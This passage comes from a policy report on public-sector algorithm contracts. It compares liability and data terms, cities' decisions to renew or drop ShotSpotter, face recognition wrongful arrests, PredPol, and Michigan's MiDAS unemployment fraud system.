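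Boilerplate, the standard text that lawyers copy from one contract to the next, accounted for 77% of the provisions. Another 5.3% dealt with transparency, such as audit rights and reporting duties, and 3.0% with cybersecurity. Only 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability, such as bias testing and rules against discrimination.

That last share is about 90 provisions. Even if each was in a different contract, at least 125 of the 215 contracts had none.

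A count like this is weak evidence of how strong the clauses are. One strict audit clause is more useful than ten vague ones, and all contracts need a lot of standard text. Kim and Kesari describe the research as ongoing and do not explain how they sorted the provisions. Their boilerplate category also includes indemnification, a promise by one party to cover claims against the other. This is one of the most important clauses after a failure, so the boilerplate matters too.

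### Who pays when the system is wrong

The City of Sacramento's *Agreement* (2025), which police staff put to the city council that September, uses SoundThinking's template for its gunshot detection service. But the contract that the City of New Haven (2022) signed for the same service uses the city's template, and the city's terms prevail wherever the vendor's attachments conflict with them.

| Term | Sacramento (vendor's template) | New Haven (city's template) |
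|---|---|---|
| Standard of quality | The software must work substantially as the company's documentation describes | The work must satisfy the city, within reason |
| Claims by injured people | The company covers them to the extent of its own fault, up to a cap | The company covers claims that result directly from its services |
| Leaving without giving a reason | Either side, with 30 days' notice | The city, with 21 days' notice |
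| Handover | The city's access ends | The company must hand over its reports and whatever would help a new contractor before its final payment |

Sacramento's contract caps the company's total liability for nearly everything at the greater of twice the annual fee or the insurance available for the loss. The contract is worth up to $2.65 million over five years, so twice the annual fee is about $1.1 million. If officers responding to a false alert injured a bystander who then won $5 million from the city, the company would first argue that the officers caused the injury, and the agreement reduces its share to the extent that city employees contributed. Even if a court put all the blame on the alert, the city would pay anything above the cap. The bystander could not enforce the agreement, because it excludes third parties.

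This is a legal form of diffuse accountability, but the agency can still bear some of the harm. In this example, the city would pay most of the cost of a successful lawsuit, so its share of the harm (*a* in the earlier switching rule) would be high. Its share is small for the more common harms that nobody sues over, such as a frightening police stop or an hour of wasted patrol time.

The warranty is also narrow, because it measures the software against the company's own documentation. The agreement disclaims any warranty of quality or of fitness for high-risk uses that need fail-safe performance. Sending armed officers to a suspected shooting is arguably such a use. The company told New York's comptroller that its product saves lives, but a city that signed Sacramento's terms could not hold it to that claim. Such disclaimers are common in software, as Nissenbaum observed.

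New Haven's contract shows that a buyer can get stronger terms. New Haven is the smaller city and bought from a single source without competing bids, so neither size nor competition can explain the difference. Starting from its own template probably helped. Two contracts are too few to be sure, however, and a broad promise does little unless the city enforces it.

### Data, secrets and the right to look inside

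An agency that wants to compare its vendor with a rival needs records of how the system performed. Under the general terms of the City of Sacramento's agreement, the city has a licence to use the alert data but does not own it, and the licence ends if the city does not renew. The data, software and training manuals are also the company's trade secrets. The city needs the company's written consent to give contractors access to the system, which would include an outside expert hired to test it.

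New York was in a better position because its police kept their own log, which both the auditors and the public defenders used. The contract was harder to get. A requester asked for it in late 2022 through MuckRock, a website that files public records requests, and *ShotSpotter Contract (New York City Police Department)* (2022) records the exchange. The police extended their deadline twice, then released a redacted copy that only the requester could open.

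The state contracts that Fergusson collected vary widely on ownership. One cooperative agreement, which covers the chatbot company Aisera, limits when the vendor may access an agency's data but does not settle who owns the predictions the system makes from that data. An Illinois contract with Thomson Reuters gives the state "sole and exclusive ownership" of everything the vendor creates under it. Even so, when Fergusson's organisation asked Illinois for documents about an unemployment fraud detection system from Pondera, a Thomson Reuters company, the state withheld several as proprietary.

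Audit clauses can also cover the wrong things. Michigan's contract for MiDAS, its faulty unemployment system, let the state inspect the vendor's data privacy and information security on site. Those inspections did not cover whether the fraud findings were correct, so the vendor could have passed all of them while the system kept falsely accusing people of fraud.

Michigan's contract for the replacement system required Deloitte to deposit its source code with an escrow agent, a neutral party that holds it for safekeeping. The state can pay the agent to check that the code is complete and matches the software in use. Fergusson presents this as a path to better audits, but Kim and Kesari conclude that neither Michigan contract had meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent performance audits.

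They have the better argument on audits, since a true copy of the code does not show how often the system accuses innocent people. Finding that out requires running cases through the system and checking the results. The escrow clause may be more useful against lock-in. Deloitte must also deposit the documentation and the names and contact details of the people who wrote the software, which would help another company take over the system if the state could obtain the deposit.

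Arizona reduced its dependence more directly by developing its own benefits system. It hires Accenture to maintain the system and support the training of state staff. The contract requires Accenture to plan for a system that runs entirely in the state's own cloud account. Changing vendors would still be disruptive, but the state would not have to replace the software and move its records at the same time.

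### The right to leave

Under Sacramento's terms, the city would have to show a material breach to terminate for default, and then give the company 30 days to cure it. A large number of false alarms might not count as a breach. If agencies could leave only by proving fault, weak clauses would explain much of why they stay.

But these cities had easier ways out. New Haven can end its contract for any reason on 21 days' notice. Sacramento can do the same on 30 days' notice, without penalty and with a refund for the unused part of the year. In exchange, the refund is its only remedy, so it cannot also claim damages for poor service. New York's police did not need such a clause because they could have let their contract expire.

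Sacramento's staff told the council that only one other company offered a system comparable to the one they wanted to keep. They said the other system would misidentify or miss gunfire for about three months after installation, and that officers would need training and would have to report its errors so that it could improve. The rival also sent its software's findings straight to the police, without an employee checking them first. These reasons concerned switching costs and the quality of the alternative, not the contract. Staff asked the council to suspend competitive bidding, which would deny rivals a formal chance to prove them wrong.

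Their evidence for the current system was weaker. They reported 4,136 alerts from 2020 to 2024, of which 3,529 came without a call from the public, and presented this as an achievement. They did not report how many of the alerts turned out to be shootings, and false alarms set off by fireworks would also raise these figures.

The agency was legally free to leave all three of these contracts. They are a small sample from one vendor, and long contracts for benefits systems may be harder to leave. Missing performance terms can explain why a vendor leaves a fault unrepaired and why the agency has little leverage to demand better, but they do not explain why an agency stays when it is free to leave.

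### Model clauses

The main effort among US local governments to improve these terms is the GovAI Coalition, which San José launched in 2023. Kim and Kesari report that it has more than 3,000 members from 900 government agencies, and that in April 2026 San José's council approved its move to an independent nonprofit. Vendors may not sit on its procurement committee, which is one of its core committees.

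San José's privacy office sorts each AI purchase by risk and approves low-risk ones quickly. For a high-risk system, the vendor must fill in a fact sheet on the system's training and test data, model type, performance and how the vendor will update it. The office assesses the system's likely impact, and security and privacy staff review the vendor's answers before the city tests the system.

Kim and Kesari want states to write similar duties into their contracts. Their minimum set of clauses would cover:

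- how the vendor stores and deletes data;
- testing for bias;
- explanations of high-risk decisions;
- notice of security breaches specific to AI;
- performance benchmarks that the vendor must meet before the agency renews.

The last clause on the list, summed up as "no test, no renewal", is the only one that bears directly on whether an agency stays with a vendor, and New York shows how it could fail. The police had a benchmark, and the company usually met it. A renewal rule tied to the 90% score would have favoured renewal in the same months when officers could confirm about one alert in eight. The benchmark has to include the harm the public complains about, and someone other than the vendor has to be able to check it.

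There is little evidence yet on how often agencies use such terms. Membership in the coalition shows interest, but Kim and Kesari don't count the contracts that contain its language, and their sample suggests that fairness clauses remain rare. Cooperative purchasing may be the quickest way to spread better terms. More than four in five of the state AI contracts in Fergusson's collection came through the purchasing arm of the national association of state procurement officials, so adding a clause to one master agreement, or leaving it out, could affect contracts in dozens of states.

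## Policing: gunshot detection, face recognition and predictive patrols

New York's police renewed their gunshot detection contract when they could have let it expire. Some other cities that used the same product and heard much the same complaints dropped it. The technology hardly varies between these cities, so comparing them helps show what else influenced the decision to keep or drop it.

### New York

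In 2014 New York City signed up for a two-year, $1.5 million trial of the system in parts of Brooklyn and the Bronx, according to Gothamist's *Policy change allows NYC to fund pilot programs with little oversight*. The police then extended it in stages to about 90 square miles across all five boroughs, and by June 2023 they had paid the company $45.4 million.

The June 2024 audit can't have surprised the New York police, because auditors had met police officials in September 2023 to discuss how few alerts officers could confirm. The auditors sent them a draft report that November, more than a year before the contract was due to expire. When the police still said they lacked time, the New York City Comptroller replied that almost six months remained.

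The New York City Comptroller's press release, *NYPD’s ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System* (2024), lists three rejections and two acceptances among the police department's responses to the office's five recommendations. The audit lists one rejection, two acceptances and two responses that neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. The department's wording, which the comptroller printed under each recommendation, supports the audit's count.

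The police rejected outright only the proposal about the renewal itself. They neither accepted nor refused a better accuracy standard. They said outsiders might misread their data if it were published, and that they would have to check whether publishing it was legal. The press office had some reason to call this a refusal, since they committed to nothing. The police agreed to press the company wherever it missed the existing 90% target and to pay its invoices on time, but neither promise required them to consider whether the system was worth keeping.

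One argument for the sensors was faster response. In June 2023 officers arrived 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about outdoor gunfire. The police fairly objected that this comparison ignores the time a witness takes to call, but the auditors' figure for alerts also leaves out the 43 seconds the company took, on average, to review each sound. The sensors' advantage is therefore larger than 1 minute 38 seconds only if callers wait longer than 43 seconds, which seems likely but which nobody has measured.

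The police also made a weaker argument, that officers who respond to an alert deter crime simply by being there, although they conceded that the effect is "difficult to quantify". By that reasoning, every trip that finds nothing is still a benefit, so no accuracy figure could count against the system.

The New York City Comptroller sent back the renewal of SoundThinking's police contract in February 2025. Its flaws included an extra one-year option and changed terms that the police had signed without the required legal approvals. SoundThinking replied that the police had asked for the extra year, and called the problem an "easily reconcilable technicality". The renewal went through later that month.

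If the vendor's account is right, lock-in is a poor explanation for New York, since a customer that felt trapped would be unlikely to ask for a longer contract. Escalation of commitment is harder to rule out, because although Jessica Tisch became police commissioner in November 2024, after the department had answered the audit, she had run its information technology bureau while the sensor network was expanding across the city.

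### Chicago

Chicago's inspector general reported in 2021 that officers found evidence of a gun crime after only about 9% of ShotSpotter alerts. Mayor Lori Lightfoot kept the system anyway. Her successor, Brandon Johnson, had promised during his campaign to end it (WBEZ, *Mayor Johnson to end ShotSpotter deal after summer*, 2024). On 13 February 2024, the city announced that it would not renew the contract, which was to expire three days later, and would switch the system off on 22 September (City of Chicago, 2024).

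Even a mayor who had promised to drop the system therefore kept using it for seven more months. His adviser Jason Lee told South Side Weekly, a local newspaper, that the police were worried about a break in operations during the summer, when the city was hosting the Democratic National Convention. The delay also meant nobody could blame a shooting death that summer on the removal of the sensors.

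Days before the shutdown, the city council voted 33–14 to let the police superintendent negotiate a new contract himself. Johnson called the ordinance illegal and promised to veto it, according to South Side Weekly's *Johnson vetoes Council attempt to wrest control of ShotSpotter*, and the shutdown went ahead on schedule.

The city had not given up on gunshot detection, however. A member of the mayor's working group told Daley and Blaisdell, also in South Side Weekly, that the group wanted some kind of acoustic system but not ShotSpotter as the company ran it. By May 2025, nine vendors had bid to supply a replacement. A year later the city had still not chosen one, and ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* (2026) reported that the procurement department had until February 2027 to decide.

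Chicago voters overwhelmingly backed a return to gunshot detection in a November 2026 referendum, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. On 18 November, the city council gave the chief procurement officer until 18 December to award a contract or explain the delay, as Lum (2026) reported in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*.

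Chicago has withdrawn its gunshot detection system but has not excluded any vendor, and more than two years later it is still trying to buy a replacement. The main drawback of changing vendors has been the time without a system. Under the old contract, the city also does not own the data that SoundThinking collected. Council members said at a hearing that this made the old system hard to evaluate, CBS News reported.

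### Contracts that ran out in 2026

Detroit's $7 million contract, signed in 2022, was due to end in June 2026 (Dailey, 2026, *Privacy, efficacy concerns continue as Detroit police seek more than $2M extension*). On 30 June the council voted 5–4 to extend it for nine months, at a cost of about $2 million.

The council's president, James Tate, had supported the system since the company first offered it to the city as a free pilot, but he voted against the extension because of its price. According to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026), he said the company had refused to renegotiate, arguing that it had been giving the city a deal all along. The extension works out at roughly $2.7 million a year, up from about $2 million under the old contract.

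This looks like hold-up, since Detroit had no other system ready and the vendor knew it. But the company expanded its coverage of the city in 2023, so the old contract may have paid for fewer sensors during part of its term. The vendor's claim is also plausible, because Detroit would pay about $53,000 a year for each of the 50 square miles covered, while New York's proposed extra year would have cost $85,097 per square mile.

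Supporters had other reasons for voting yes. Councilwoman Renata Miller said many residents do not call 911 about gunfire because they fear being identified as witnesses. A week before the vote, officers following two alerts had found a seven-year-old boy with a gunshot wound, and his mother told the council that he would otherwise be dead. The police were already evaluating proposals from several vendors, according to BridgeDetroit's *ShotSpotter contract extension approved*, so the extension gave them time to compare vendors, which New York never did. In its request for proposals, the city also envisioned sensors in two more precincts, Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026) reported.

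The safety committee of Denver's council backed renewing the city's ShotSpotter contract to the end of 2026, although several members had concerns (Axios, *Denver may spend millions more on controversial ShotSpotter tech*, 2021). In August 2026 the police announced that they would let the contract expire. They were asking whether a new vendor could provide "greater public safety benefits", according to Denver7's *Denver police letting ShotSpotter contract expire after more than a decade*.

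The contract runs until 31 December, so Denver has not yet stopped using the system. It has reduced coverage by 13%, removing sensors from areas with the fewest alerts, and has no other vendor lined up. Denver7's *Denver leaders are deciding the future of gunshot detection technology* explains that, because some alerts are doubtful, police respond only if the system reports at least three shots, if someone also calls 911, or if the alert comes from a known trouble spot. An agency can adopt this rule without the vendor's help. The rule limits the waste that New York's auditors measured, but police risk ignoring a real single shot.

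Denver received 25,217 alerts between 2020 and June 2026, and they led to 655 arrests and 721 recovered firearms, according to police figures in Axios' *Denver police explore ShotSpotter alternatives* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 38 alerts.

New Bedford, Massachusetts, had used the sensors since 2011 but dropped them from its budget in June 2026. Its police chief, Jason Thody, said people had called 911 in 76% to 90% of shootings and other gunfire incidents, so the police usually heard about them without the sensors. Officers had confirmed about a quarter of more than 700 alerts over five years, according to The New Bedford Light's *Only 24% of New Bedford ShotSpotter alerts confirmed as gunshots*. The sensors cost about $800,000, or roughly $4,600 for each confirmed incident.

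The contract ended on 30 June, but officers were still receiving alerts in August. A police spokesperson told The New Bedford Light that the company had continued the service while the two sides discussed terms. SoundThinking says in its annual report that it sometimes provides the service for months after a contract expires, without knowing whether the customer will renew.

ShotSpotter's vendor keeps ownership of the sensors and sells cities access to the alerts. A 2022 company email, reported by South Side Weekly, estimated that a few hundred sensors were still in place in San Diego, whose contract had ended the year before. A city that has left can therefore return to its old vendor almost immediately, whereas a rival would have to install a network first. The standard switching-cost model leaves out this advantage for the incumbent.

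### Councils against their police

In some cities, elected officials ended the service over police objections. Cambridge Day's *Council drops ShotSpotter in close vote* (2026) reports that the council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had used the sensors since 2014, voted 5–2 in May 2026, with two abstentions, to stop within 90 days. The city manager and the acting police commissioner had both asked to keep the system. Councillors cited privacy and the chance that federal agents could obtain the data, according to GBH's *Police support ShotSpotter after Cambridge City Council votes to end gunfire detection* (2026). Both concerns would apply even if every alert were accurate.

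The city council in Durham, North Carolina, voted 4–2 in March 2024 against a three-year contract for ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system. The system had run there only since November 2022 and had missed three shootings early in 2023, two of them deadly, according to Duke Chronicle's *Durham City Council votes to end controversial ShotSpotter program* (2024).

Little Rock, Arkansas, began using gunshot detection in 2018 with a federal grant. The city's board later voted 5–3 against a $188,000 renewal that the city would have had to fund itself, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the technology.

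Sacramento's council approved the extension its staff had asked for. It also ordered the police to report every year on false positives, arrests, recovered guns and how outcomes differed from those of ordinary 911 calls, according to Government Technology.

| City | Who decided | Stage of the contract | Reasons and complaints | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Police | Renewal option | Danger of going without; no time to evaluate | Renewed to December 2027 |
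| Chicago | Mayor, against most of the council | Expiry, then a seven-month extension | Campaign promise; cost and accuracy | Off since September 2024; replacement pending |
| Detroit | Council, 5–4 | Expiry | Victims nobody calls 911 about; price | Extended to March 2027; bids under review |
| Denver | Police | Last months of the contract | Another vendor might do better | Due to lapse on 31 December 2026 |
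| New Bedford | Police, during budget cuts | Expiry | Low accuracy for the price | Lapsed, but alerts continued |
| Cambridge | Council, against the police | In use | Privacy and federal access | Council ordered an end within 90 days |
| Durham | Council, 4–2 | End of a first contract | Missed shootings | Not extended |
| Little Rock | City board, 5–3 | Renewal with city money | Cost | Ended |

Phoenix's council also renewed a gunshot detection contract, by 8–1 on 2 December 2026. The city does not belong in this table because its system, FireFLY, comes from a different company, so the findings against ShotSpotter do not directly apply. The police own their 291 sensors but pay up to $6.1 million over five years for the subscription that makes them work, as Buchanan (2026) reported in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*. Owning the sensors would therefore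 save Phoenix little if it changed vendors.

### Whether the sensors work

Keeping gunshot detection would be reasonable if it reduced gun crime or saved people who had been shot. More studies have examined its effect on crime than on survival, and the crime results are discouraging. Buchanan quotes two 2026 reviews, one concluding that the technology "has not resulted in consistent crime reduction" and the other finding "an absence of evidence" that it improves public safety.

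The effect of gunshot sensors is hard to measure because police put them where gunfire is worst. Crime often falls after an unusually bad year anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison can make the sensors look more effective than they are. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing places that got sensors with similar places that did not. Mitchell Doucette and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of ShotSpotter Technology on Firearm Homicides and Arrests Among Large Metropolitan Counties*, did this for 68 counties from 1999 to 2016 and found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. But a county is much larger than the few square miles that sensors usually cover, so a real local effect might not have shown up in the county figures.

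Dawson Kinsman and colleagues (2026) studied 911 calls reporting gunshots in Detroit between February 2018 and November 2022. BridgeDetroit reported that in the areas that got sensors in 2021, these calls fell by 47% at first, but the effect disappeared after about a year. People may have fired fewer shots during the initial drop, or residents may have stopped calling because they assumed that the sensors would report the gunfire. If residents stopped calling, the system would partly have replaced free information with information the city pays for. A policy brief from the University of Michigan (2026) uses the study to argue that Detroit should spend the money on community violence intervention instead.

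Chicago's shutdown of its gunshot detection system could have been a good test of the technology, but nobody has used it as one yet. Robert Vargas of the University of Chicago compared police response times in the six months before the shutdown with the six months after. Response times improved, and Johnson cited the study as proof that the city was better off. But Vargas did not include responses to gunshots, and he told the council that a single comparison of this kind "cannot carry that weight". He also said that the slower responses and extra deaths predicted by the system's supporters had not happened. This counts against a very large benefit, but a small one could easily be hidden by everything else that changed in Chicago that year.

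The argument that gunshot detection saves lives depends on the sensors finding victims whom nobody reports. SoundThinking says that more than 80% of gunfire can go unreported to 911, while in New Bedford callers had reported at least three-quarters of known incidents. Both figures could be true, because police learn of few shots that nobody reports and that leave no evidence. But shootings that wound someone usually do leave evidence, so New Bedford's figure is probably the better guide to how many victims only the sensors would find.

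Some such victims exist, and it would not take many to justify the fee. US transport officials value a prevented death at more than $13 million when they assess safety rules. By that standard, Detroit's sensors would be worth their cost if they saved one additional life every five years, leaving aside officers' time and any harm from needless police stops. Detroit's police chief said the alerts had potentially saved 114 shooting victims in 2025. If even a few of those people would otherwise have died, the extension was well worth its price, although the city might save more people by spending the same money on something else.

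Nobody knows how many would have died. Divya Ramjee, one of Kinsman's co-authors, told Michigan Public that the study could have been more conclusive with data on death rates, ambulance times and what happened to victims. Detroit has since arranged a review with the University of Michigan. New York was best placed to settle the question, with ten years of alerts and the country's largest police force, but it renewed its contract without trying to do so.

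### Why some left and others stayed

Cities found it fairly easy to drop gunshot detection. Those that did had no replacement ready and went back to relying on 911 calls. Officials barely mentioned ordinary switching costs, such as moving records or retraining staff, among their reasons. This is to be expected with a stand-alone tool, and it means that switching costs do little to explain New York's renewal.

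Budgets explain more about these decisions on gunshot detection. Police in New York and Cambridge wanted to keep the system, while police in Denver and New Bedford, both short of money, decided to drop it. Little Rock dropped it when the city had to replace a federal grant with its own funds. Agencies seem to examine the value of alerts more closely when the fee competes with something else they want. This fits the switching rule, in which an agency counts the full fee but only part of the harm to the public.

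Officials' wish to avoid blame fits the timing in Chicago, and it probably helped the supporters in Detroit, who voted days before the Fourth of July with a rescued child's mother in the room. It does not fit the decision in Cambridge, where the council ended the service only weeks after a local shooting.

New evidence of failure seems to have mattered less than who was in office. Chicago decided to drop the system two and a half years after its inspector general published his findings, and in the meantime voters had elected a mayor, Brandon Johnson, who had promised to end its use. Escalation theory would also predict this pattern, but Johnson made his promise as a candidate, so electoral politics is the simpler explanation.

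### Face recognition in Detroit and Britain

Police face recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces and returns the closest matches, which detectives are supposed to treat as leads. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after the software matched his old driving licence photo to a blurry image from a shop's camera. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a photo line-up. He spent about 30 hours in custody for a theft he had nothing to do with. Detroit police also wrongly arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in 2023, both after face recognition searches.

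Williams's case became national news in June 2020. Three months later, Detroit's council voted 6–3 to extend the contract for its face recognition software. If the council had mainly wanted to avoid blame, it would probably have let the contract expire.

Williams sued the city, which settled in June 2024 by paying $300,000 and agreeing to new rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face recognition result, or only on a line-up that follows directly from one. The department must also train officers in the technology's errors and review cases since 2017 in which it led to an arrest warrant.

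The city kept the software but restricted how officers use it, which was a sensible response to this failure. The software produced a wrong match, but detectives and a line-up procedure turned that match into an arrest. A rival product would have made mistakes too, though perhaps fewer. The timing also fits diffuse accountability. The software, detective, witness and magistrate all contributed to the arrest, and the strictest rules came only after the city had to pay in a lawsuit in which the vendor was not a defendant.

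British police kept using a face search tool for a less defensible reason. In December 2025 the Home Office, which oversees policing, published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of the software that forces use to search the Police National Database. At the setting tested, searches for people who were not in the test database produced a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

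Forces could have reduced these errors by raising the threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a match. According to the Guardian, police chiefs raised it in 2024 after they learned of the bias, but reversed the decision the following month because forces complained about losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches must have been correct, but the figures do not show how many.

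In terms of the switching rule, the forces bore all the drawbacks of the stricter setting, while the harm of the looser one fell mostly on people they might wrongly investigate. The fix required only a change of setting, which no contract prevented. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm, which showed no significant bias in independent tests, and planned to try it out in early 2026.

### Predictive patrols in Los Angeles

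PredPol, software that grew out of research by academics and the Los Angeles Police Department, used records of past crimes to mark small squares on a map for officers to patrol. In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), George Mohler and colleagues reported that the algorithm predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as a human analyst, and that patrols that followed it reduced crime by about 7%. Several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol.

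The department's inspector general reviewed the programme in March 2019 and could not establish whether it worked, partly because the records of how long officers spent in the squares were unreliable. The department kept using the programme until April 2020, when its chief, Michel Moore, ended it. He cited the pandemic's pressure on the budget and denied that critics had forced the decision.

Activists had campaigned against PredPol for years because they believed it sent officers back to the same Black and Latino neighbourhoods, so Moore may have had more than one motive. A budget cut lets an official drop a system without admitting that it failed. Still, his stated reason matches those given in New Bedford and Little Rock, and PredPol was another stand-alone tool that the police could stop using at once.

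PredPol later renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. Wired reported that year that SoundThinking, which sells its own patrol software, had hired Geolitica's engineers and moved to buy its patents.

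## Benefits: fraud detection and eligibility systems

A state needs a replacement before it can drop the software that determines who gets unemployment pay or health insurance, because the payments would otherwise stop. This makes the software harder to abandon than gunshot sensors, which a police department can drop and go back to relying on 911 calls. If switching costs keep agencies with failing vendors, they should matter most for benefits systems.

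Most of this software applies rules that officials and programmers wrote, such as recording fraud when someone fails to answer a letter, rather than patterns that machine learning finds in data. Its faults should be easier to find and fix than those of a trained model, because anyone with access can read the rules.

### How MiDAS decided that people were guilty

When Michigan asked for bids on a new unemployment system in 2010, its top priority was to cut costs, Bridge Michigan reported in 2020. The state owed the federal government almost $4 billion in unemployment costs from the Great Recession, and auditors had said its staff were too reluctant to accuse claimants of fraud. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, helped write the request for proposals and managed the project. FAST Enterprises built the $52 million system, MiDAS, which went live in October 2013.

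A December 2020 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, sets out how the system handled fraud:

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what the claimant had reported, and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post.
3. If the claimant did not answer in time, it recorded that she had knowingly misled the agency. If she did answer, certain choices led to the same finding, even when she said she had not meant to give false information.
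4. It demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the amount, and gave her 30 days to appeal.
5. If she did not appeal, it sent a bill with interest and then intercepted her tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The software could not judge whether anyone intended to deceive, so it treated a failure to respond as proof of intent.

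The case is named after Patti Jo Cahoo, who stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, and she did not respond. In May 2015 it charged her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

Many of the discrepancies came from averaging. Employers report wages by the quarter, while people claim benefits by the week. A worker might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging assigns her $500 in wages for every week of the quarter, so she appears to have been working while she claimed.

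### Where the 93% error rate comes from

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a partial review. By January 2017, the state had re-examined 22,427 of about 53,600 cases and overturned 20,965 of them, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The rate was lower in the finished review, which the Michigan Talent Investment Agency summarised that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

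| Cases from October 2013 to August 2015 | Reviewed | Share the state reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first batch | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, all cases | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then a member of staff | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases without an appeal | 62,784 | 70% |

The error rate was very high whether or not the final total includes the first batch. If it does, the state reversed about 74% of the remaining computer-only cases, so the first batch was not typical.

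The usual count of 40,000 falsely accused people needs a similar correction. The state reversed about 44,000 cases, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), but some people had more than one. The state's cases involved 49,910 people in all. If the people it cleared had the average number of cases, the reversals covered roughly 32,000 to 35,000 people, not counting anyone who had already won on appeal.

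A reversal cleared a person of fraud, but not necessarily of having been overpaid. The agency said that most of the people it cleared had been overpaid, though unintentionally. But the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report on cases handled by staff, attributed 72% of the reversals to averaged wages, which can make it appear that someone was overpaid when they were not. Both statements could be true if averaging was less common in the cases the computer decided alone.

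Staff applied the same decision rules as the computer, and the state reversed 44% of the findings they helped make. That rate was far lower than for findings the computer made alone, though the cases may have differed in other ways. Because the error rate was still very high with staff involved, much of the fault lay in the rules, which the agency had supplied.

### Who paid for the false accusations

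FAST turned the agency's rules into code. CSG advised the agency to average earnings when better information was missing, and to change a culture in which staff hesitated to accuse people. The agency ignored CSG's advice to have examiners review the computer's recommendations. But the request for proposals that CSG had helped write called for a system that could decide every type of case "without staff intervention".

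In court, both companies argued that the state had made the decisions. In 2021, the judge refused to dismiss the claims against them because they had helped build the system and a jury could find its results foreseeable (*Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, FindLaw). He had already refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused. In June 2023, an appeals court gave two agency supervisors immunity, ruling that no earlier case had clearly established that their procedures were unlawful (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw).

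The four remaining plaintiffs settled with the two remaining companies for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Both companies denied responsibility, and FAST's side said the plaintiffs had conceded that the company caused none of the harm. Michigan refunded $20.8 million and settled a separate class action for another $20 million in October 2022. Excluding their legal fees, the vendors paid less than half of one percent of the combined total.

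The agency ended the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, 22 months after MiDAS went live, and did not need a new contract to do so. Its director ordered the change after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. A month later, a US Labor Department official warned her that an automated system could not lawfully make such findings. She replied that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit.

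Keeping FAST at that point needs little explanation. The agency had supplied the faulty rules, and a rival would have coded the same ones.

### Eleven more years with the same platform

The agency's later decisions are harder to explain. It kept extending FAST's contract year by year, including a $4.28 million extension in the fall of 2019. By then its director was Steve Gray, who had helped expose the false accusations as an advocate for claimants. Contrary to escalation theory, the new director kept the system while complaining about it. In June 2020 he told lawmakers that it "shoots us in the foot" by generating needless queries that only a phone call could resolve. He also described vendor lock-in, acknowledging that the state was not well placed to replace FAST before the contract ran out that August.

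The problems worsened during the pandemic, when Michigan flagged 540,000 of its 1.7 million claims as possible fraud, freezing payments for weeks or months. The state also asked FAST for more than 150 changes to the program. Some of the flags were justified, since criminals were filing false claims across the country. Deloitte later estimated that Michigan had paid about $8.5 billion in fraudulent benefits, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Taps Vendor to Overhaul Embattled UI System*.

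In November 2022 the agency chose Deloitte over four other bidders to replace MiDAS, at a projected cost of $78 million over ten years. FAST was one of the losing bidders, so the state had not excluded it. Bridge Michigan reported that the agency had hoped to decide by August, so the search was under way before the $20 million settlement. The pandemic failures and $85 million in one-time state funding for this and other technology projects are more likely reasons for the timing than the settlement.

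Some accounts date the replacement of MiDAS to 2022, but the old system had four more years to run. When the two sides signed in April 2023, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023) promised a fully working system within two years. The schedule then slipped twice:

- The agency planned to launch the tax functions for employers in December 2025, but technical problems delayed them until February 2026.
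- It planned to launch the benefits functions in summer 2026, but they started on 9 November.

Michigan's replacement system, now called MiUI, is running, and the old online portal is permanently offline (Daily Press, *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI*, 2026). In 2022 the agency said the change would not interrupt services. However, it closed its website, phone lines and local offices for a week to move the records, and warned that some payments might be late (Briscoe, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*, 2026).

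Julia Dale, director when the agency chose Deloitte, argued that replacing MiDAS earlier might have left the state in the middle of an upgrade when the pandemic hit. That would be a good defence of waiting in 2018 or 2019, but the replacement took four years from choosing a vendor to launch, so Michigan could have finished before the pandemic if it had chosen one in 2015.

Lower fees could not have justified the switch either. Extending the old system cost $4.28 million, and the new contract averages $7.8 million a year, though the two may not cover the same work. The agency had to count on the new system doing less harm and being easier to change. Dale gave the second reason when she said the old system had "hamstrung" the agency.

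### Deloitte's eligibility systems

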